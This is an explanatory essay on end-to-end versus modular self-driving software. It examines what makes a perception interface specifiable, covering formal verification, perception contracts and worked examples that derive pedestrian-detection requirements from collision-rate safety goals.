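# End-to-end learned driving and the loss of a perception interface that can be specified

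## Modular and end-to-end driving systems

Self-driving software turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second, and engineers have organised it in two broad ways. A modular stack divides the work among separate parts (perception, prediction, planning and control) that pass defined data to one another. Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or control command, and training determines the form of any data in between.

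The first commercial systems were mostly modular. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) traces the industry to the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless car contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency, and describes the vehicles of the following years as versions of one architecture. By late 2026 the best-known developers had all moved some distance towards end-to-end training.

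A modular driving system has a perception interface, the set of quantities about the outside world that perception passes to planning, such as a pedestrian's position and walking speed. Engineers can write requirements for those quantities and test them. The move to end-to-end driving troubles safety engineers because an end-to-end system does not have to contain any such quantities.

### One pedestrian, four modules

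A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) along a city street. Forty metres ahead, on the right, a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. The figures that follow are invented, but a modular stack passes data of this kind.

| Module | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images, in some cars also lidar (laser ranging) and radar | Pedestrian, probability 0.97; 40 m ahead, 3.5 m right of the car's centreline; walking left at 1.4 m/s |
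| Prediction | The object above, a map | Crosses, probability 0.7, in the car's path from 1.8 s to 3.2 s; waits at the kerb, probability 0.3 |
| Planning | Objects, predicted movements, route, own speed | Stay in lane; slow from 13.9 m/s to a halt over 5 s, stopping after 35 m |
| Control | Planned path, measured speed and position | Brake command for 2.8 m/s² of deceleration; steering near zero |

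In a modular driving system, the perception module does the hardest conversion, from sensor data to a few numbers describing each object. A network trained on images with labeled pedestrians finds the pixels that show a pedestrian and assigns them a class. Geometry or a lidar return gives the pedestrian's position on the ground, and comparing successive frames gives a velocity. The later modules use these numbers and have no access to the pixels.

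Prediction extends that row into the future. The car is about two metres wide, so a person who starts 3.5 metres from its centreline and keeps walking enters the strip of road it will cover after 1.8 seconds and leaves it after 3.2. Without braking, the car would reach her after 2.9 seconds. The planner compares candidate paths by risk, discomfort and delay, and chooses one that stops five metres short of her. Control converts that path into pedal and steering commands and corrects them when the measured speed differs from the planned speed.

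If a modular car fails to brake for a pedestrian 40 metres away, an engineer can use the log to find which module was at fault. Perception may have placed her at 60 metres or missed her, or it may have placed her correctly while prediction gave her crossing a probability of 0.02. Someone could check the distance estimate with a tape measure, without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

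### Some terms from safety engineering

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or one of its parts must do, for instance that perception shall report every pedestrian within 50 metres with a position error below half a metre. Verification is the check that the system meets its written requirements. Validation is the wider check that a system meeting them is adequate for real use, since a requirement can be wrong or missing. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person in its path.

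The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend a driving system to operate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a modular stack can use evidence about each module as well as the whole car.

### End-to-end designs, from one number to many

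The term "end-to-end" covers very different driving systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies it to any system whose learned mapping from inputs to outputs has a driving action or a motion plan as its final objective. This definition deliberately includes systems with plenty of internal structure, which differ in how much of that structure a person outside the network can read.

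The oldest end-to-end design maps road images straight to a steering command. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN did this at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 with a small neural network. NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same in 2016 with a modern image-processing network and steered a car on real roads. NVIDIA trained it by behaviour cloning, which adjusts a network until its output matches what a human driver did in the same situation. An observer can read only the steering command, so if such a network drove at a pedestrian, nobody could tell from the logs whether anything inside it had corresponded to a person.

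The same image of a junction can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, a problem researchers solved by giving cloned networks a route command. Small errors were harder to deal with, because they take the car into positions that human drivers rarely occupy, where the network has had little training and makes further errors. Developers also changed the output. Most recent networks produce a trajectory, a series of positions at successive moments, which a separate controller tracks. Guan and colleagues point out that a trajectory can be tested for collisions or for leaving the road, while the effect of a steering command depends on the state of the vehicle. Developers can therefore read the planned motion, but still not the estimate of the street that the network used to plan it.

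Another family keeps named internal stages and trains them together. UniAD, published in 2023, has blocks for detecting objects, tracking them, mapping lanes, predicting movement, estimating which patches of ground will be occupied, and planning, all designed to improve the final plan. An outsider can read its boxes, tracks, lanes and forecasts as well as its trajectory. But the blocks pass learned vectors to one another, and the boxes are decoded from those vectors, so being able to read the boxes does not establish that they constrain the plan. Guan and colleagues distinguish networks that learn to detect objects only as a training aid, and lose the detection output in deployment, from networks that keep it in the running car.

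Vision-language-action models are large language models extended to accept images and trained to produce driving actions. One example is EMMA, a 2024 research model from Waymo based on Google's Gemini. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* show that it takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. EMMA could also output objects and road layout. The readable outputs of these models are the trajectory and any text they write, which may include an explanation of the manoeuvre. Guan and colleagues list risks including a mismatch between explanation and action, delay, hallucination and poor judgement of distances.

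Some systems are hybrids, which several makers call compound AI. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who lead the Israeli driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, took the term from writing on chatbots. Their example is ChatGPT, which answers a long multiplication by writing and running a short Python script. The separate parts of their driving version include a "sensing state", which gives the location of road users, lanes, drivable paths and obstacles.

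In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) describes a General Motors design in which a shared encoder turns sensor data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training and is not assigned by anyone. Decoders turn the embeddings into readable tracks and maps. The trajectory generator receives both the embeddings and the decoded tracks, and guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins act on the trajectory it produces. An outsider could read the tracks, the map, the trajectory and the guardrails' results, but information about a pedestrian can reach the plan through the embeddings without appearing in any track. Agarwal treats this as a strength because it avoids the bottleneck of the old interface. It also means that a correct list of tracks no longer accounts for everything the plan depends on.

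### Why developers moved

The oldest complaint about modular driving systems is that errors pass from one module to the next. Suppose perception, prediction and planning each handle 99 scenes in 100 correctly, and their faults are independent. The chain then handles about 97. This is only a rough illustration, because real faults are not independent and a sensible planner leaves a margin for perception error. The more serious complaint is that a module's objective may not match the needs of driving. Guan and colleagues observe that a perception team may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, so that a misplaced parked van counts as much as a misplaced pedestrian. Hawke and colleagues, who worked at the London company Wayve, add that prediction cannot be fully separated from planning. Whether a pedestrian steps out depends partly on whether the car slows down,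 but a prediction module that runs before the planner has no information about what the car will do.

The second complaint is that the interface loses information. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a transcribed conference talk, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, called the boundary between perception and planning ill-defined and lossy, and said that carrying uncertainty across it was very hard. Hawke and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, whom a fixed list of categories may misclassify. The table also has no columns for the gaze or posture of the pedestrian at the kerb, or for the phone perhaps in her hand. An engineer can add columns, but the developers reply that nobody knows when the list is complete.

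Elluswamy also argued that engineers cannot write human preferences down as code. His example is a car that crosses briefly into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Engineers would have to write a rule for weighing the puddle against the use of the oncoming lane. This objection applies more to hand-written planners than to perception, and a learned planner that worked from a readable list of objects would largely address it if the list included puddles.

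Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that end-to-end training lets a company do without the people who label objects in images and employ fewer of the programmers who connect modules. He called the approach seductive but dangerous for safety. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that end-to-end training saves money. They write that Mobileye generates its labels automatically and that the connecting code has only moved into the preparation of training data. Tesla, for instance, had to remove clips of human drivers rolling through stop signs. Bugs in that preparation may be harder to find than bugs in the car's software.

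The companies find scale the most persuasive argument for end-to-end driving. Recordings of ordinary driving need no labels, so an end-to-end system can train on as many as a fleet supplies. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's figure that Tesla's fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Hawke and colleagues argue that hand-made interfaces limit what a system can gain from such data.

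Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz answer with a calculation about a system that still fails in 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours of driving. Together these cause one failure per million hours. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one per ten million, so the developer must eliminate 900 of the 1,000. A million cars driving an hour a day will meet one such situation daily, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that the job would take about three years, on the generous assumption that every repair works and breaks nothing else. Their estimate holds the rate at one a day, but the remaining situations turn up less often as the list shrinks, so the expected time is roughly 2,300 days, or more than six years. They concede that nobody knows the true distribution of rare failures, which could make the job easier or harder. Their case for modules also depends on the claim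 that each module needs far less data than the whole system.

End-to-end developers have adopted part of that claim. The same article describes a network with one output for vehicle control and another for the sensing state. Tractors are rare, and they stand at the roadside far more often than they block the lane, so a network that must also report every vehicle learns about them from many more recordings. The readable output therefore helps train the network, whether or not it is useful to a safety engineer.

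### Who runs what in late 2026

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities and reports more than 200 million miles without a driver. For some time, outsiders did not know what kind of system its cars used. When Yoshida asked around in 2025, Koopman had heard speculation about a switch to end-to-end but did not know whether it was true, and a Waymo spokesperson said only that pure end-to-end models "aren't enough". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, gave the first full outline of the system. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings. A second, trained using Gemini, handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses the outputs of both to produce predictions, maps and trajectories, and training signals flow back through all three components. A separate layer in the car then verifies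 each trajectory.

This system is end-to-end by the definition of Guan and colleagues, and it contains readable objects. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, likewise said that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network and that a network with modules can qualify. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, dismissed the old arrangement of many small models as "modular spaghetti" and also rejected a single black box. He said the checking layer, which tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, is itself AI-based.

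In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai warned that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no chance to reload. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view because rivals with simpler systems threaten its lead. Outsiders also cannot confirm how much the network's plan depends on the readable objects and how much on the embeddings beside them. The December account does not disclose this, or how often the checking layer rejects a path.

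Tesla describes a system near the end-to-end extreme. Elluswamy said in October 2025 that one network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, without explicitly perceiving vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can prompt the same network for objects, traffic lights, a three-dimensional map of occupied space or an answer in plain language. He called these outputs auxiliary and said that only the control actions matter in the car. He also said that the outputs give some guarantee of safety, but he presented no measurements in the talk to support this. Someone who sees a pedestrian drawn on a screen therefore knows that the network can produce that output, but not whether it played any part in the braking. Some of these cars now run without a person at the wheel. According to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese feature of September 2026, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no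 steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin that month, and Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas by 22 September.

Wayve promotes a single foundation model for the whole driving task, but its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and a writer for Understanding AI could find no description of what it does. He suspects that Wayve and Tesla both play down the modules in their systems because investors prefer a simpler account. This fits what Hawke and colleagues at Wayve wrote in 2021. They expected interpretable methods to work alongside the learned driver and catch specific failures, and they kept classical control for following the path.

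For the remaining companies, the public record consists more of stated positions than of products. Agarwal presents compound AI as the basis for every GM system from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, but he names no vehicle that runs it and gives no measurements for the advantages he lists. Mobileye's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, called end-to-end approaches "an engineering nightmare" in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023). Eight months later they softened their position slightly, allowing that a well-engineered system might include one part that skips the sensing state.

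Bosch, the German parts supplier, claims to have cars on the road that use separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, which its engineers can train together. Mathias Pillin, the chief technology officer of its mobility business, presented the design in Vienna in 2025 and said one advantage was that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. An audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were, and according to Yoshida, Pillin gave no good answer.

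## What makes a perception interface specifiable

Every driving system passes data between stages of computation, and an engineer can document the size, format and rate of the data at any of these handovers. Such a document describes a software interface well enough for two teams to connect their programs and for a test to reject a message that arrives late or has the wrong length. A specifiable perception interface must also support requirements about the street, such as a limit on the error in a pedestrian's position, that someone can check without examining the network's internals.

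A quantity supports requirements of this sort, and makes them worth checking, if it meets four conditions:

1. Reference: the quantity names something in the world.
2. Independent measurement: people can measure that thing by other means.
3. Sole route: information about that thing reaches the planner only through this quantity.
4. Stable meaning: the quantity still names the same thing after developers retrain the network.

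### The case for each condition

The reference condition comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) defined a requirement as a condition on the environment in which a machine will work. A customer for a lift wants it to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button, and can say so without mentioning the motor or the software. Pamela Zave, who developed the approach with Jackson, writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". The pedestrian's distance is a fact about the environment, but a number inside a network is a fact about the machine, so a requirement on that number doesn't protect anyone until someone shows what it corresponds to in the street.

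Jackson illustrates independent measurement with a warehouse. A computer can calculate from recorded deliveries and dispatches how many widgets should be in stock, and a person can count them. Only the count can expose a theft. He also cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A "pedestrian" output could fail in the same way if it tracked zebra crossings instead of the people who tend to be near them. Separate measurements of where the people were would reveal the fault.

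The sole-route condition fails if the planner receives embeddings as well as the pedestrian's position, as the General Motors planner does. Engineers can still write a requirement on the position and check it, but they can no longer argue that the car will stop for her because perception reports her correctly and the planner stops for every person reported. The plan also depends on the embeddings, so it may change when the reported position does not. The thesis *Between environmental perception and decision-making* notes that dividing up a vehicle's validation presupposes that engineers can specify and demonstrate the performance of each component. A second route does no harm if its contents are specifiable too, as with a stored map that also gives the position of the kerb.

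The outputs of a perception interface need a stable meaning because developers retrain perception networks often. An end-to-end network may contain units with distinct functions that a researcher can find and interpret. But Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, warned that such structure emerges in training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. This was part of their argument for keeping machine learning inside components. A requirement written for such a unit could stop applying with each new version. Even when the meaning of an output is stable, performance can change. A retrained pedestrian detector may miss people whom the old one found, and an engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that changing one learned model can cause drastic changes elsewhere in the system.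 Engineers have to test the new detector again, but they can use the same requirement.

### Four candidate interfaces

| Interface | Reference | Independent measurement | Sole route | Stable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Yes, with blurred categories | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Drivable-area map | Partly, since "drivable" mixes surface and law | Mostly | Depends on the design | Yes, under a fixed convention |
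| Occupancy grid | Yes | Yes, though probabilities need many cells | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Learned feature vector | No | No | Can hold | No |

An object list can be specified well because its columns have units. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a research prototype of an emergency brake, includes a requirement that perception place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their actual position at ranges up to 80 metres. Surveyors could check this on a test track, and a simulator already records the true positions. A hand-written planner that divides distance by speed also helps define what those columns must contain. However, the list holds only what perception has found. A missed pedestrian has no row, so requiring every row to be accurate is not enough, and engineers must also require a row for every person actually in the street.

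A drivable-area map marks the ground on which the car may travel. Surveyors can measure a kerb to the centimetre, but a gravel shoulder is harder to classify because a car could cross it in an emergency but should not do so on an ordinary drive. A bus lane has an excellent surface but is closed to cars by law at certain hours. Two careful surveyors could map the same street differently unless engineers record surface and permission separately or write down a convention.

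An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and gives each a probability that something is in it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) suggest in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that telling objects from non-objects may be completely specifiable even where recognising pedestrians is not. Engineers can check the grid against lidar measurements. They can't judge a single cell value of 0.6 as right or wrong, so they have to collect many cells with that value and check that about 60% of them were full. The grid doesn't record what type of object fills a cell, which the planner needs to know. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a pedestrian's movements are hard to predict, so a car should plan more cautiously around her than around an object that obeys simple physics. A grid could show a pedestrian and a litter bin as identical columns of full cells and still meet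 every requirement on occupancy.

The learned feature vector is an interface only in the software sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied one in a research model with a single front camera. The model condenses the image, a route instruction and the car's last four seconds of motion into 384 numbers. Its later layers use these numbers to propose 50 paths and score them. All image information reaches those layers through the 384 numbers, so the vector meets the sole-route condition better than many object lists do.

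The vector fails on reference. Gagvani and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the vector as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested 9,000 images with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route instruction and the car's own motion. Some features responded when the researchers edited an image to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. But how strongly a feature responded to an edit was only weakly correlated with how much amplifying it affected braking (r = 0.172), and the direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. The tests used recorded drives, so the model's choices could not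 affect what happened next. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) also extracts human-readable concepts from an end-to-end model and connects them to the scores of candidate paths. Learned features can therefore be meaningful, but people name them after training, based on what seems to activate them. If no one can say what a number refers to, it cannot be checked against an independent measurement.

The vector also lacks a stable meaning. Suppose the next layer begins by multiplying the vector h by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ gives the same result, since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The car drives exactly as before, but the numbers in the vector have changed. A training objective that scores only the driving does not determine which of these versions the network learns.

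### The CAMUS formulation

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) expresses the separation of perception from planning mathematically. It starts with a simulator, a program g that renders a scene description s as an image g(s). The description lists the pedestrians, their positions, the weather and everything else the simulator needs. A driving system f turns the image into a driving command. The aim is to prove a property such as "the car avoids every pedestrian" for all the images the simulator could produce, including untested ones.

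With images alone, the attempt fails before any proof can start. A formal property needs a set of cases to cover, and nobody can describe the set of all images that contain pedestrians. Most arrays of pixel values are noise, and no known formula picks out the ones that show a street. Images also come without a list of the people in them, and a program that extracted the list without error would already have solved the perception problem. With scene descriptions, the engineer knows where the pedestrian is because he or she put her there. The property becomes a relation Φ between the scene and the command:

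for every s, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues then split f into perception p, which turns an image into a scene description, and reasoning r, which turns that description into a command. Perfect perception would undo the rendering:

for every s, p(g(s)) = s.

Exact recovery means that p composed with g is the identity. This may be impossible, so they also give a tolerant version, in which the distance between s and p(g(s)) never exceeds some ε. A separate group of properties covers r alone and requires that the command it gives for a description obey the driving rules. The two proofs can be combined only if r obeys the rules for every description within ε of the truth. If ε is half a metre and a pedestrian is 40 metres away, the planner must stop safely for any reported distance between 39.5 and 40.5 metres.

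The benefit is that engineers could reuse the perception proof. Pedestrians look much the same in different countries, but traffic law may differ, so engineers would prove perception once for each set of trained weights and prove r again for each set of rules. Proving r should be easier, because r works on a much smaller input than an image. Retraining p would require a new proof of the same property.

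According to Girard-Satabin and colleagues, combining perception and reasoning in one model makes safety properties harder to formulate, even though end-to-end training can work much better. Their example property has two parts: the system detects all pedestrians, and it avoids all the pedestrians it detects. A merged network has no output that represents detected pedestrians, so the first part cannot be stated. A change in traffic law would also require a new proof of everything from pixels to command.

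This does not show that engineers cannot state properties of a merged system. The formula with f does not refer to the split, and the experiment in *CAMUS* does not use it. In that experiment, a small network receives black-and-white images with obstacles one pixel wide and must signal a change of direction whenever an obstacle lies in the lower half of the image. The simulator makes it possible to express this requirement, while the split makes the proofs smaller and reusable.

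The guarantee covers only the scenes that the simulator can generate. Someone would also have to translate a realistic simulator into logical formulas, which the 2019 paper left for later along with the results of its small experiment. Hidden objects are another difficulty. Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that the tolerant version does not need each scene to produce a unique image. But p gives one answer per image, so the formula requires any two scenes that look identical to lie within 2ε of each other. A street with a child hidden behind a parked van looks the same as the street without the child, and no perception network could satisfy the formula for both. Engineers would have to limit the requirement to visible people and give the planner a separate rule for hidden spaces.

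### Nobody has defined a pedestrian

Supporters of end-to-end driving can reply that the modular interface was never fully specifiable. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and for Bosch, made much the same point in 2012 in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes that each step of a design refines a complete specification. Spanfelner and colleagues argued that object recognition breaks this assumption because nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes. Developers instead supply samples, which are only a partial specification. This leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements, and tests of the individual parts can establish only that the learning software works as software.

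Their examples were vehicles and obstacles, including a drinks can that a radar mistakes for a car. Salay and colleagues asked the question that later writers took up: "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A dictionary does not answer it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) follows Merriam-Webster from "pedestrian" to "a person going on foot", and from "person" to "human", and gets no further. Salay and Czarnecki tried logical conditions. Anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Anything eight feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian, but this rule does not exclude most litter bins, which are shorter. Adding more such conditions does not solve the problem, because legs and torsos are as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians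 are.

Engineers fill the gap with examples. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the training set as the way machine learning engineers specify the concept, and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the data an implicit specification. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because it is finite and a specification has to cover cases that nobody has collected.

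Current practice also falls short on the sole-route condition, as the General Motors and Waymo designs show. Companies publish too little about their older modular stacks to show how many also pass learned features to the planner. An engineer quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* said that it was hard to write precise specifications for every function of a driving stack, and that teams instead had high-level measures such as safety and comfort.

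The objection is right about category names, but it is much weaker against the other columns of an object list. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a specification for pedestrian detection may include: pose, extent, dynamic state and activity. Position, size and speed have units, and anyone can measure them once people agree that a person is there, which they can do without a definition. Jackson accepted that every rule for recognising things in the world has hard cases, and asked only that it be good enough for the system's setting. "Is a bird" will do for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. Two people looking at a wheelchair user on the kerb will agree that the car must not hit her, and engineers can settle most doubtful cases in advance, such as a mannequin in a shop window. They can't do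 this for the 217th number in a vector of 384, because nobody knows what would make 0.83 the wrong value for a given street.

How much an end-to-end system gives up therefore depends on which quantities it leaves out. If it exposes no positions, speeds or occupied space, it gives up things that engineers could specify almost completely, so the loss is not only one of degree. If it exposes no categories, it gives up a partial specification made of examples, conventions and limits on height. The sole-route condition does come in degrees, because plans depend on a bypass more in some designs than in others, and a dependence test can estimate how much. The gap that Spanfelner and colleagues described also exists in modular stacks, but it lies inside perception there, so the planner can work on quantities with agreed meanings. In a pure end-to-end system, the gap runs from the camera to the trajectory,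 which is the first quantity that anyone can check in metres and seconds.

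## Deriving perception requirements from a safety goal, with and without the interface

A half-metre error in a pedestrian's estimated position is harmless if the planner stays two metres away from her, but can be fatal if it leaves no margin. Engineers therefore cannot set limits for perception by studying perception alone. They start with a safety goal for the whole car, such as a maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians, and use the planner's behaviour to work out what perception must provide. This process, called requirement decomposition, relies on a rule that computer scientists use to reason about large systems one part at a time.

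### The assume-guarantee rule

Under the assume-guarantee rule, the whole system is safe if perception's error never exceeds some limit e and the planner is safe for every input within e of the truth. The planner's engineers assume the limit that the perception engineers guarantee, so each team can check its half without the other's software. The version of the *CAMUS* formula with tolerance ε applies the same rule to simulated scenes.

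A moving car needs a version that holds over time, because an error at one moment changes where the car is at the next, and so what its camera records. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe one, the perception contract. Let x be the true state of the car and the road around it, and let R be a set of safe states. The contract M gives, for each x, the set M(x) of reports that count as close enough. It has two conditions:

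1. Conformance: for every x in R, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, perception's report lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: for every x in R and every report in M(x), the controller's response leaves the car in R a moment later.

A car that starts in R gets an acceptable report, moves to another state in R and gets another acceptable report there, so it never leaves R.

Engineers can also work backwards from the controller to find how much perception error it can tolerate. The method in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) fits a set of likely perception outputs to recorded data, then adjusts the set's size and shape so that the control program stays safe for every output in it. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that takes a contract for the whole system and another for the controllers, then computes the remaining contract for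 object detection. This ties detection rates to the probability that the vehicle behaves safely.

The evidence that a perception network meets its requirement is weaker than the derivation of that requirement. Engineers can analyse a control program, but nobody has a complete model of how fog changes a neural network's output, so they check conformance on data. Miao and colleagues simulated 45 cruise-control scenarios in which errors by the perception networks led to a safety violation. They learned from data which true states could have produced each network output, and made the car respond to the riskiest of them. This kept the car safe in 33 scenarios, and they attributed the 12 failures to their learned model not covering all of the networks' real errors. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves a limit on perception error, but only for situations close to the training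 data.

### A pedestrian at 50 km/h

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real car. A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian crossing the road. Its computers and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and in that time it covers 6.9 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another v²/2a = 16.1 metres, so the car needs 23.0 metres to stop.

The engineers also want a gap of 2 metres between the stopped car and the pedestrian, so the response has to start while she is at least 25.0 metres away. The planner receives only the reported distance. If the position error can reach 0.5 metres, a report of 25.5 metres may mean that she is at 25.0, so the planner has to act on 25.5. Perception must have confirmed her by then, meaning it has enough evidence to rule out a false alarm. If perception first detects her at 40 metres, it has about one second before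 the car reaches 25.5 metres, in which a camera running at ten frames a second takes about ten pictures.

The 25.5-metre requirement applies only to this planner on this road. If the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s² in the wet, perception must confirm the pedestrian at least 33.6 metres away. An extra tenth of a second of delay anywhere in the car adds 1.4 metres, and an extra metre of position error adds one metre. The teams can trade these quantities against each other because they all convert into metres of road.

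The requirement must set a permitted failure rate as well as a distance, since no perception system confirms every pedestrian in time. Suppose the car must brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours of driving, or 0.1 times an hour, and its makers tolerate 10⁻⁸ collisions an hour in these encounters. If every failure to stop ends in a collision, the chain from camera to brakes may fail in at most 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in ten million.

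The engineers might split that failure probability by allowing 5 × 10⁻⁸ for perception, 3 × 10⁻⁸ for prediction and planning, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for control and the brakes. This split is valid even if the failures tend to occur together, because the probability that at least one part fails is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. The complete requirement for perception is then to confirm the pedestrian by 25.5 metres and place her within half a metre of her true position in all but 5 encounters in 100 million.

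If the car has both a camera and a lidar, and either one can confirm that a pedestrian is there, engineers can split the detection requirement between them. Two channels that each miss one pedestrian in about 4,500 will both miss the same one in about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of encounters, provided their failures are independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the car industry allows engineers to split a requirement between redundant elements only if those elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, each element inherits the full requirement.

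### How published methods set the numbers

Researchers have worked through the same steps for more realistic cars. They first determine how much error the planner can tolerate, which depends on how much harm they are willing to accept.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) considers a car that keeps itself centred in a motorway lane. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is 31 m/s. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must stay below 10⁻⁸ an hour, of which 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ is allotted to perception. Perception's error in sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. The limit applies to consecutive frames because it takes a long run of errors to steer the car out of its lane. A second requirement lets the software extrapolate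 lost lane markings for 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames, so 143 frames last about 1.4 seconds.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, accept much larger errors. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. As a stand-in for the planner, they used responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a formula that Mobileye's leaders published for the minimum safe distance between cars. In simulations of 334 cases of a car cutting in on a Chinese motorway, RSS avoided every collision, while a model of a "competent and careful" driver from a United Nations regulation had three collisions.

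For a car travelling at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h, RSS requires a gap of 109.4 metres. Yu and colleagues assumed that the true gap was shorter than the car's perception reported and that the leading car braked hard, then calculated the difference in speed at impact. They accepted crashes with a difference of up to 50 km/h, which allows a position error of 17 metres. From that they derived a limit of about 10 km/h on the error in the other car's speed. The RSS distance is only just enough in their worst case, so a developer who wanted no contact would have to add a margin or allow no position error.

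### From collisions to missed frames

Nobody can stage enough encounters to observe a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, so a useful derivation ends in something that happens often enough to count. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that earlier safety cases did not connect the safety goal to a measure of this kind. One published template included both a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but no steps linking them.

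They fill the gap with a risk budget. The budget starts with the probability that a perception error causes a crash, assuming the rest of the car works as designed. They divide this probability among dangerous patterns of error, such as missing an oncoming car while waiting to turn left. The limit for each pattern is the product of three probabilities: that the situation arises, that perception makes the errors, and that a crash follows. They then break down the errors by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowding, and finally by frame.

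Their example is a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Simulation and simple physics showed that the car will crash if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds at the wrong moment. At ten frames a second, that is five frames. The tracking software keeps a vehicle on its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues counted misses in recordings from Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight:

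| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| The same, with a 99% margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

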